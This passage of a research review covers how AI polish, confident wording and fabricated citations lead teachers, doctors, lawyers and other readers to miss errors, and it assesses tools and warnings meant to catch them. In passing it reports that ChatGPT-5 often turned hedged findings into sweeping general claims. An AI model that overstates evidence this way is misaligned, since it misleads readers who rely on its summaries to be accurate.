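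Field experiments could provide evidence from conditions closer to ordinary work. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses one in which The Washington Post randomly gave some of 37,561 readers AI answers citing up to five articles, although Li and Aral write that only search companies can test such designs on real users. A similar trial inside a consultancy could record which citations staff open before a report goes out.

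Opening a few citations would also give a signer less protection than it seems to. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 5 of them bad, and she opens 10 at random. Even if she recognises every bad citation she opens, she has a 58% chance of finding none. She would then have more confidence in the 90 citations she didn't open.

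## Experiments on polished presentation and confident tone

Readers of a long report will check only a few of its citations, so whether they catch an error depends largely on whether something in the text makes them suspicious. Clumsy grammar or tentative wording can prompt a second look, but a language model easily removes both.

### One proposal in three versions

In an experiment published by August 2026, the research group at the office software company Atlassian recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and analysed 903 responses after discarding suspicious ones. Each person read one of three versions of an internal proposal to reduce IT help desk requests by building a self-help website. The first version was rough. The second had AI polish, which the company defines as corrected grammar, added formatting and business language in place of plain words. The third was also polished, but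 it was labelled "Status: Early Draft" and explicitly asked for feedback.

Every version of the plan had the same two flaws. It didn't say how employees would learn to use the website, and it measured success by website traffic instead of the number of help requests. Readers of the polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback. They were 1.7 times as likely to agree that the author had put in a lot of effort, and 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalised.

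Atlassian doesn't give the share of readers who found each flaw. A 22% drop could mean a fall from 50% to 39%, which would matter a great deal, or from 10% to about 8%. The company does call the drops significant. If it means statistically significant, and each version had about 300 readers, then at least a third of the people who read the rough version must have found the first flaw, and more than half must have found the second. With smaller shares, the differences would not have been statistically significant.

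The experiment has not been peer-reviewed, and the published account of the method is a few paragraphs long. A language model coded all the open-ended answers, with no mention of a human check. The experiment also measured whether readers pointed out a flaw, so it could miss flaws they noticed but didn't mention. Some of the drop may come from tact towards a colleague whose work looked finished. A client reading a consultancy's report has less reason to be tactful, so that part of the effect might not carry over.

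Readers could find both flaws by thinking about the proposal, without opening a source. Neither was a bad citation or a wrong figure. The result is therefore evidence that polish can weaken criticism, though the effect largely disappeared in management. It doesn't show that polish stops people from opening links.

### Slower reading, fewer flaws

People spent 62% more time reviewing the polished draft and read it 31% slower. This fits poorly with the fluency account, in which readers believe a text because it is easy to read. The polished draft doesn't seem to have been easier to read, and its readers weren't skimming.

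It was probably longer as well. If reading speed fell by 31%, each word took about 45% more time, so a 62% increase in total time would mean about 12% more words. Business language tends to add words and slow readers down, so it could explain both figures. The extra length could also have made the flaws harder to spot, regardless of how finished the draft looked.

Readers seem to have held back criticism of the polished draft because they thought it was finished, an explanation that fits the results better than ease of reading does. When the polished draft was labelled "Early Draft", the share of readers who rated it as highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and willingness to criticise returned to the level of the rough version. The share who credited the author with a lot of effort rose slightly, from 64% to 69%, so respect for that effort doesn't seem to explain why readers had held back.

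One weakness of this reading is that the label came with a request for feedback, which might be enough on its own to make people speak up. Atlassian says that combining the label and the request almost entirely removes the effect of polish, but it publishes no flaw detection rates for the labelled version. The figures it does give measure how finished the draft looked and how willing people were to criticise it.

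### Confident wording

A text can also seem finished because it never expresses doubt. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied only how certain an explanation sounded. They recruited 800 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

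Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had one planted error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). The team then varied the wording. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral one "likely" and "suggests", and the confident one "definitely" and "without doubt". The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. Workers said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

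| Wording | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

In the team's statistical model, confident wording lowered the log-odds of detecting an error by 0.49 compared with neutral wording, which multiplies the odds by about 0.61. For example, a detection rate of 50% with neutral wording would fall to about 38% with confident wording.

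The drop in the table is smaller, from 47.0% to 40.5%, and some of it may be a drop in false reports of errors. Workers reported an error in 58% of the flawed explanations on average (39% to 69%, depending on the type of error) and in 15.5% of the sound ones. The three rates in the table average only 46%, so they almost certainly include the sound explanations. The coefficient of −0.49 has a similar problem. In the model, the effect of tone can differ by type of error and sound reasoning is the baseline, so strictly the coefficient describes the effect of tone on reports of errors that weren't there, and a drop in those would be an improvement.

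Confident wording probably does hide some real errors. Park and colleagues found that tone had the largest effect on explanations with a missing step, which was also the hardest kind of error to find. Workers noticed a missing step 39% of the time, compared with 69% for a contradiction and 66% for an invented detail. The first flaw in the help desk proposal was also an omission. In a research summary, the equivalent might be a result reported without the adjustment behind it, and a reader would find no hint of the omission in confident prose.

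### Why a survey of trust would miss the effect

Trust was 2.70 with both neutral and confident wording. A company that measured only trust would conclude that a confident tone does no harm.

The trust ratings were too imprecise to show the change. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the error rated their trust at 3.12, and those who caught it at 1.99. If confident wording makes another 6.5% of readers miss an error, and each of them trusts the system 1.13 points more as a result, average trust rises by only 0.07 points, which is less than the margin of error of almost 0.2 points on each average. The experiment therefore shows only that any change in trust was small, not that there was none.

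Trust also depended heavily on whether people agreed with the verdict, with a correlation of 0.82 between agreement and trust. When the reasoning was sound, 4% of workers reported an error if the verdict matched the benchmark's moral label, compared with 27% if it contradicted the label. Some people apparently took a conclusion they disliked as proof of bad reasoning. The reverse is more worrying for a research summary, because a client who likes a report's conclusion may never check it for errors.

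Moral judgments about pictures are very different from cited reports, and they have no source that a reader could open. The workers also had to say whether the reasoning contained an error, which ordinary readers don't have to do. Park and colleagues suggest testing the effect on text alone.

### Hedges, tense and length

In a different task, confident wording did change what people reported. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people judged a model's answers to questions. They were least confident in an answer when the explanation included "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the model sounded certain. This is compatible with the result from Park's team because the studies asked different things. These experiments asked how likely one answer was to be right, which the wording directly addressed, while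 Park's team asked whether people would trust the system with similar judgments in future.

The same experiments varied the length of the explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found in a trivia experiment that explanations increase agreement with wrong answers. They also found that explanations made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. A paragraph of explanation adds content as well as length, so the drop in follow-up questions may not be due to length alone.

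Cautious wording doesn't always make a finding less believable. For *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) took 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine and wrote each as a general claim ("statins reduce the risk" of heart problems), in the past tense ("reduced"), and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). They had 432 people rate the sentences on scales from 1 to 5, and added 100 runs of two chatbots to the analysis.

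Respondents thought the past-tense claims applied to fewer people than the general claims did (by 0.36 points) but found them slightly more credible (by 0.05 points). They also thought the hedged claims applied to fewer people (by 0.30 points) and found them somewhat less credible (by 0.14 points). A summary that changes "reduced" to "reduce" can therefore make a finding seem to apply more widely without changing any numbers, which is a change of scope, one of the statistical distortions described earlier.

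Models may be inclined to replace a hedged finding with a general claim. Asked how best to report a result, 64% of human respondents chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the general claim without a hedge. ChatGPT-5 chose the general claim in 52% of its runs, and one of its explanations was that hedging can "dilute the message". This isn't true of every model, as DeepSeek's choices were closer to the human ones.

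### Signs of quality in research abstracts

These experiments used short, artificial texts. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) used real abstracts from machine-learning papers. They had 69 readers with relevant training compare three versions of each abstract: the original, one edited by a small language model, and one the same model wrote from the full paper. About half the readers knew which was which. The others guessed the origin of 98 abstracts and got 35 right, about as many as expected by chance.

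Readers who didn't know an abstract's origin treated smooth, flowing text as a sign of credibility. One wrote that connected, consistent sentences made an abstract sound "more logical and trustworthy". Some readers took technical detail as a sign of expertise, but others found it a barrier. Numbers mattered as well, and one reader complained of "no numbers in the abstract which makes it not trustworthy". An AI-generated summary can easily include flowing text, technical detail and numbers, even if the numbers have no source.

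The remarks show which cues people mention, but not how much each one affects their judgment. Only six remarks concerned coherence and twelve concerned technical detail. A language model sorted the remarks into themes, and one researcher checked a sample of the results. The abstracts had no planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether a reader impressed by an abstract's flow would overlook a false claim.

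Polish may not always impress readers. Those who knew which abstract a model had edited chose it 55% of the time, while those who didn't know had no clear preference. If the editing had made the abstracts more convincing, both groups should have preferred the edited version. Perhaps published abstracts are already so polished that more editing adds little. The rough notes in the help desk experiment left much more room for improvement.

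### Length and formatting in votes on model answers

Much larger datasets come from websites where people compare chatbots. The French government runs one called Compar:IA, where users enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 of these votes, covering 116 models, to see which features of an answer were associated with winning.

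Of the formatting features, bold text had the strongest link to winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 9.1% for headings and 6.6% for lists. When the team also accounted for length and vocabulary, the figure for bold text fell to 11.0% and the link for lists was no longer statistically significant. Length itself raised the odds by 8.3%. These advantages are small, since 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 52.6%.

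In the fuller analysis, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after a single question, but by only 3.1% when they had asked at least two. The link between varied vocabulary and winning barely changed. A voter can see bold text at a glance but has to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, which would explain these figures if people who continue a conversation read more closely. But users decide for themselves whether to continue, and their reasons may also affect how they vote.

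The advantage of bold text also seemed to vary by subject. In an analysis of formatting alone, it was 64% for politics, 44% for law and 36% for health, compared with 22% across all topics. But Zilinskas and colleagues warn against giving this order much weight, because the smaller groups have wide margins of error.

Studies disagree on whether formatting or length matters more. *WorldPM* (2025), which examines programs that predict human preferences, found that length had more influence. Arena.ai, which runs a similar comparison site, has adjusted its leaderboard for style by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

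These results don't prove that formatting misleads voters. Bold text and headings may partly be signs of real quality, because a model that understands a question better may also organise its answer better. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing their model rankings with seven ability benchmarks. If formatting only misled people, removing its influence should have brought the ranking closer to the benchmarks. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with all seven, although each difference could be due to chance. They conclude that separating the two explanations would take an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed.

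### Preferred layouts and missed errors

A vote for an answer also doesn't show whether the voter would have caught an error in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) measured both preference and error detection. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six layouts. Some of the reasoning had one planted error, and participants had to pick the step that contained it.

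| Layout | Chosen as favourite | Planted error located | False alarm on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

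The favourite layout, which set out a plan before carrying it out, was one of the worst for finding mistakes. People located the error in it 57.1% of the time, compared with 95.5% for plain step-by-step text. They also saw errors that weren't there more than twice as often with the planned layout.

More structure didn't always make errors harder to find. People located 90.5% of the errors in another highly structured layout, which divides a problem into smaller ones, though they also raised the most false alarms with it. Judging from the percentages, some layouts received only about 20 judgments of flawed reasoning, so a few participants could have changed how the layouts ranked. Lim and colleagues also had GPT-5 write each version separately, so the versions differed in wording, length and detail as well as layout. Any of these differences could have affected how easy the error was to find.

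### Formatting alone

Wording has had the cleanest test of any feature of polish, because Park's team changed only the markers of certainty in the text. Atlassian changed several features at once, so its result could come from the business language, the formatting, the grammar or the extra length. None of the studies described here kept the content fixed while adding or removing a table or chart, or while comparing a precise figure such as 15.07% with "about 15%".

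There may never have been such a test of formatting alone in a cited research report. The experiment would be simple to design. Two groups would read the same sentences with the same citations and planted errors, one as plain paragraphs and the other with headings, bold text and bullet points. But each group would need about 390 people for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of errors found, and about 1,560 for a drop from 50% to 45%.

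Tables would need a separate test because they can help readers check claims as well as impress them. Suppose a report claims that graduate unemployment fell between 2022 and 2023, and a table beside the claim gives 5.4% for 2022 and 6.1% for 2023. The table makes the report look more professional, but it also lets the reader see that unemployment rose.

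## Studies of experienced professionals

Most people in the experiments on citations and polish had no special training in the material they judged. A doctor or lawyer might notice errors that these participants missed, and would have more to lose by letting one through. The claim that age and rank make readers less likely to be swayed by polish comes from an experiment by Atlassian, a software vendor. Academic experiments, mostly with artificial tasks, support the claim that teachers and doctors defer to wrong AI output. Explanations of why professionals skip checks rest mainly on observation, interviews and what lawyers told judges after being caught.

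### Teachers given a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. For about half the teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the rest, one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too generous. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or an AI system, then asked the teachers for their own mark.

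When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI, which is about 14% further. The paper's abstract gives 22%, based on a regression that adjusts for subject, region and personal characteristics, where the difference is 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the suggestion was too generous, the averages were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, and the difference was not significant.

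Goulas and colleagues report average distances from the fair mark, not how many teachers caught the error. An average of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers gave the fair mark and half left it at 5, or that everyone gave 6.5. If all of them had accepted the suggestion, the average would have been 3, so on average teachers corrected only about half of the harsh error, and less of the generous one, whoever they thought had made it.

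The teachers could find the right mark just by counting, so the effort of checking can't explain why the AI label mattered. They also had little at stake under either label, since the researchers donated €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, whatever mark the teacher gave. Automation bias would predict the result for harsh marks, but it doesn't explain why the label made no clear difference to generous ones.

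The paper's explanation is that a harsh AI seems competent, so teachers leave its mark alone. However, after choosing their own mark, the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when its mark was harsh, so the label can't have worked by giving them a higher opinion of the marker. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

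### Doctors given a wrong classification

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would learn from experience that an AI was wrong. They recruited people who said they were doctors through a survey platform. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the drug had the same effect on both groups.

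For each patient, the doctors decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
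| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, doctors who followed the AI made its mistaken classification look right. The average doctor treated about 27 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others, so about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would have recovered. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to look only at the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

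In the second experiment, about 21 of the 30 patients in each group would have recovered with or without treatment. The doctors still rated the useless drug as moderately effective, and rated it about 20 points higher for the "highly sensitive" group. They may have counted only recoveries that followed treatment, which would have numbered about 16 in that group and 8 in the other.

Every participant saw an AI classification, so these experiments don't show that the doctors deferred because it came from an AI. The team had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users who weren't told that the classification came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring may have been sensible. The disease was invented, so the doctors' medical knowledge was no help, and doctors normally have good reason to follow an established classification.

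A smaller trial, reported by NEJM Clinician, gave doctors a task closer to their work. The 44 physicians, who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions were correct.

### Evidence that experience helps

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Among people without medical training, the explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians stayed about as accurate when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's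 department. But physicians also deferred more if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

In an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

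Atlassian's results are more reassuring. In its experiment on a proposal with two planted flaws, polish did not meaningfully change how often managers, or workers aged 46 and over, found the flaws. Entry-level staff and workers under 30 found them far less often when the proposal was polished. Atlassian calls age and experience a "natural firewall".

That conclusion is too strong for the published evidence. Atlassian gives no detection rates or sample sizes for these groups, and doesn't say whether the difference between managers and junior staff was statistically significant. If 100 managers read each version and half of them found a flaw in the rough one, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points. A drop from 50% to 39% could then easily be mistaken for no effect. Managers also tend to be older, so the two findings may largely describe the same people.

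### Why the results differ

Atlassian varied the polish of a document that readers believed came from a colleague, while the Greek experiment varied whether a mark seemed to come from an AI. A manager could be unimpressed by business language and still defer to an AI.

Knowledge of the subject probably explains part of the difference. A manager who has seen staff ignore a new website may ask how employees will learn to use this one. A physician can compare an AI's diagnosis with skin conditions seen in practice, but can't do this for an invented disease. Knowledge can't explain all of the difference, though, because the radiologists knew how to read mammograms and still followed many wrong suggestions.

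The timing of the AI's answer may matter as much. The radiologists and the doctors treating the invented disease could see the AI's answer while deciding, and the skin study suggests that this weakens even physicians' judgement. Readers of a research summary are in the same position, because they see its conclusion before any of the sources.

The Greek results on age point in the same direction as Atlassian's. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers under 51 (0.46 points) and none on older ones, but the confidence intervals overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution. The effect didn't vary significantly with years of teaching, so if older professionals do resist AI errors better, it may be because they are warier of the technology rather than because they know their work better. Teachers with postgraduate degrees or high confidence in their technical skills also deferred to harsh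 AI marks, so neither seems to protect against deferring to AI.

Goulas and colleagues point out that the deadlines and fatigue of real marking might make teachers rely more on an AI, while the ambiguity of the work might make them think harder for themselves. None of these experiments asked professionals to check the citations in a long report, and the closest evidence comes from observing researchers at work.

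### How academics decide what to check

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 11 doctoral students and 5 postdoctoral researchers. They used a language model for half an hour on a research task they had already planned, thinking aloud as they worked, and then answered questions. They didn't know beforehand that the study was about verification. The participants were trained researchers, but ten had worked on their topic for a year or less, so most were not experts on it.

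Knowing the subject sometimes led participants to check the output. One looked closer because the model had merged two items in a list she was reading about. But another accepted a suggested concept because she knew it and its best-known author. Being new to a topic made some participants more careful and others less so. One said of an unfamiliar method, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful."

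Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other research. This can save effort, since much of what a model suggests never reaches a paper. However, Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the checking may never happen. By the time a researcher needs the information, they may also have forgotten which notes still need checking.

A successful check could lead to fewer checks afterwards. One participant confirmed that a quotation was genuine and then accepted the next two without looking. Others searched a source for the model's exact wording and could not find it because the model had paraphrased. Nine participants said they did not trust language models but used them because they were useful.

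A sample of sixteen people is too small to show how common any of this is. Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the think-aloud method misses quick, silent decisions not to check. Thinking aloud may also have made participants more careful than usual.

### Why lawyers still file invented cases

Lawyers know their field, have a duty to check the authorities they cite, and risk a public penalty if they don't. In 2023 some could plausibly plead ignorance. Fortune (2023) reported that Schwartz, a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, told the judge, "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases."

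That excuse has become much weaker. Pfefferkorn writes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has continued despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence. Damien Charlotin, who keeps the international database of such cases, told Scientific American (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*) that the number of decisions has levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter.

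The lawyers' own explanations describe several different failures:

- **They didn't know anyone had used AI.** This has been the most popular excuse since 2023, often with the blame placed on a junior colleague, according to beSpacific's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, which summarises a review by the news site Ars Technica.
- **They thought they already knew the answer.** A partner at Butler Snow asked ChatGPT for cases to support what he considered a well-established legal position. He added them to a draft without checking, as ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings* reports.
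- **They checked only part of the citation.** In a New York shipping case, the lead lawyer confirmed that the cited cases existed and were relevant, but did not compare the quotations with the judgments, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025).
- **They lost track of what they had checked.** Two lawyers defending a client in Florida deleted research they had vetted and kept research they had not, as Law360's *Attys For Alleged Fox Hacker 'Deeply Regret' Fake AI Citations* reports.

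Knowing more law would not have prevented most of these errors. The Butler Snow partner skipped the check partly because he felt sure of the law, and he may have been right about it. An expert can easily miss a false citation for a correct legal point because the claim itself seems right.

These explanations are weak evidence about motives. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* drew on formal explanations and apologies in court records, and lawyers facing a penalty have good reason to choose the most forgivable story. Judges concluded that some had lied about using AI. Lack of time is also a likely reason, but a lawyer might not want to admit it.

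### When each person relies on another

Maxim Topaz, who has studied AI for 15 years, led the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references. He began it after finding that an AI tool he had used to polish his own paper had inserted a reference to a study that doesn't exist. The reference passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," Topaz told Bove (2026) in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*.

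His knowledge would have helped only if he had known there was a new reference to check. The lawyers who say they didn't know a colleague had used AI describe a similar problem. Knowing a field helps people recognise a suspicious claim, but someone still needs the time to check it and has to see checking as their job.

A consultancy's report or a scientific paper passes through several people, and each can reasonably expect another to have checked it. The author trusts the software or a junior colleague, the reviewer assumes the author has read the sources, and the client assumes a fee of several hundred thousand dollars covers checking. Reviewers may not know that the author used AI. Bove describes a medical journal that found AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, although only 9% of researchers had disclosed it when asked. He also mentions a study suggesting that more than half of researchers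 use AI when reviewing other people's papers.

No experiment described here tests this chain of assumptions directly. The study of teachers came closest, because each teacher reviewed a mark supposedly given by someone else. They left almost half of even a colleague's harsh error in place. But no group marked the exercise without a suggested mark, so the study can't show how much of that was due to relying on the first marker. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction.

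Adding reviewers can make a report less reliable if each of them then checks less. Suppose one person, knowing that nobody else will look, checks 60% of the references and recognises every bad one among them, so 40% of the bad references get through. If three people with the same skill each check a random 20% because they are counting on the other two, about 51% get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

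## Checks, warnings and penalties that have been tried

Software can check every reference in a report, including those that go unchecked when each reviewer relies on the others. However, most programs tested so far check only whether a source exists.

### Models that check their own links

Rao and colleagues, who measured how often commercial systems invent web addresses, also built urlhealth, a tool to catch invented addresses. It requests each page and classifies the URL as live, dead (stale), likely hallucinated, or unknown (for instance, because the site blocks automated visitors).

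Three models used the tool while answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions. They could check their links, correct them and check again.

| Model | Links that did not open, without the tool | With the tool | Verdict "unknown", with the tool | Average rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 4.1 |

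The improvement is large, but the final rates probably understate the problem. For GPT-5.1, the paper's breakdown lists 0.6% of links as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated, a total of 2.4%. The breakdown covers all the links the model proposed, so it may include some that it later removed. The team also opened a sample of unknown links in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If that share applies here, it adds about 2 percentage points to the rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude and 1 to the rate for Gemini.

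The tool helped a smaller model much less. With gpt-5-nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers did not work, and 48 hallucinated addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. The model called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. Rao and colleagues suggest a stricter design that lets a model cite only pages it has visited.

### What a working link leaves open

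A working link can still lead to a source that doesn't support the claim. The constructed example cites Ferrand's article on student debt for a graduate unemployment rate.

Correcting links could make an error harder to find. Suppose a model cites an invented URL for the unemployment claim, and the tool flags it. The model searches again, finds Ferrand's article about students and cites that instead. Any reader could have noticed the dead link, but a reader now has to read the article to discover that it doesn't support the claim. The urlhealth trial doesn't show how often this happens, because it didn't check whether the cited pages supported the claims.

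Other programs do check whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. Rao and colleagues describe one, SemanticCite, that is 84% accurate. At that rate it would misjudge about 16 citations in a report with 100. It also needs access to the source, which paywalls often prevent.

### Reference checkers and false alarms

A reference checker looks up a work's title, authors and other details, not just its link. A checker that flags too many genuine references wastes its users' time, and they may start to ignore it.

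*CiteAudit* reduces false alarms by searching in stages. The software first compares a reference with those it has already verified. If it finds no match, it searches the web, and if that is inconclusive, it searches Google Scholar, publishers' pages and preprint archives. It flags the reference only if this last search fails too. The title must match closely, but the rules allow for different ways of writing an author's name, and for the changes of year and venue that occur when a journal publishes a preprint. For a garbled reference, the software identifies the incorrect detail and shows the correct record, so a person can resolve the problem quickly.

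The team tested the checker on references from real manuscripts. It caught 444 of 467 faulty ones (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 correct ones (5%). GPTZero's checker caught 338 and wrongly flagged 1,358, or 47% of the correct references. The team is a rival of GPTZero, and the 47% figure fits poorly with GPTZero's screening for the ICLR conference, where the company sent only about 1.3% of references for a manual check.

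Artificial tests can badly underestimate false alarms. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the correct references in a set the team had built itself, but 48% of the correct references from real manuscripts, which are messier.

Someone checking a single report can tolerate a false alarm rate of 5%, since forty correct references would produce about two false alarms and *CiteAudit* takes 11 seconds per ten references. The same rate is a serious problem for a publisher, because most references are genuine. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were fabricated in August 2025. At that rate, 10,000 references would include 27 fabricated ones. The software would catch about 26 of them but also flag about 514 genuine references, so roughly 19 out of 20 flags would be wrong.

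### Warnings to readers

Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for such tasks. Students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, according to Scientific American. The warning had no significant effect on whether students checked the mathematics answers, and few did. Some said they already trusted AI's mathematical ability. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines.

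These explanations fit the view that readers skip checks when checking seems to take more time than it's worth. A warning can make a reader think an error is more likely, but a deadline makes each minute of checking harder to spare. The article doesn't report how much more often the students checked, or whether they caught more errors.

The short notice that accompanies ChatGPT's answers seems to do less. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read an explanation, credited to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The margin of error is wide enough that the notice could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also followed the advice so rarely that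 a warning had little room to make them more cautious.

Other experiments measured whether people believed false information, and their results conflict. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025), a study of 208 Korean adults, a warning about hallucination made people less likely to accept false information. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with a combined 1,223 people. A warning lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. Correcting the false information did reduce the article's influence, but someone must find an error before it can be corrected.

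Warnings may work best when they lead people to check. In *Chat but Verify*, an experiment with 477 people, an AI assistant gave false information and offered a way to verify it. Using that option made the information seem less credible to participants.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School paid participants for correct answers and told them after each question how they had done. Shaw told Scientific American that both measures reduced reliance on faulty AI answers, but neither eliminated it.

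### Confidence labels

A general warning applies equally to every answer, whereas a *factuality indicator*, such as a confidence label or a list of sources, is meant to show which answers need checking. Warren and colleagues tested several kinds of indicator in their screenshot experiment, run in June 2025 and published in October 2026.

Some answers came with a label of high or low confidence, some with a figure of 85% or 30%, and some with a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt. The team showed both high and low confidence with correct and incorrect answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62, and the effect was similar whether the answer was right or wrong. Showing confidence can therefore help only if the system is usually more confident when it is right.

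The indicators stopped having an effect once participants learned whether the answer was correct, but this matters little because nobody needs a label by then. A greater limitation is that the experiment measured people's impressions, not whether they checked.

Confidence labels could discourage checking. In interviews, people disagreed about what "confidence" meant, and one took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several preferred to see excerpts from the source, which would make each check quicker. Atlassian found that labelling a polished proposal "Early Draft" made readers more willing to criticise it, even though the label didn't indicate how accurate the proposal was.

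### Checking sentence by sentence

Liu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis*, describe a more thorough method, which they taught to 18 health professionals in Taiwan. The course took about 16 hours over two days:

1. The writer uploads the source documents to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from the documents it is given.
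2. The tool drafts statements of at most 25 words, each understandable by itself. One might read "Unemployment among recent graduates rose from 5.4% in 2022 to 6.1% in 2023."
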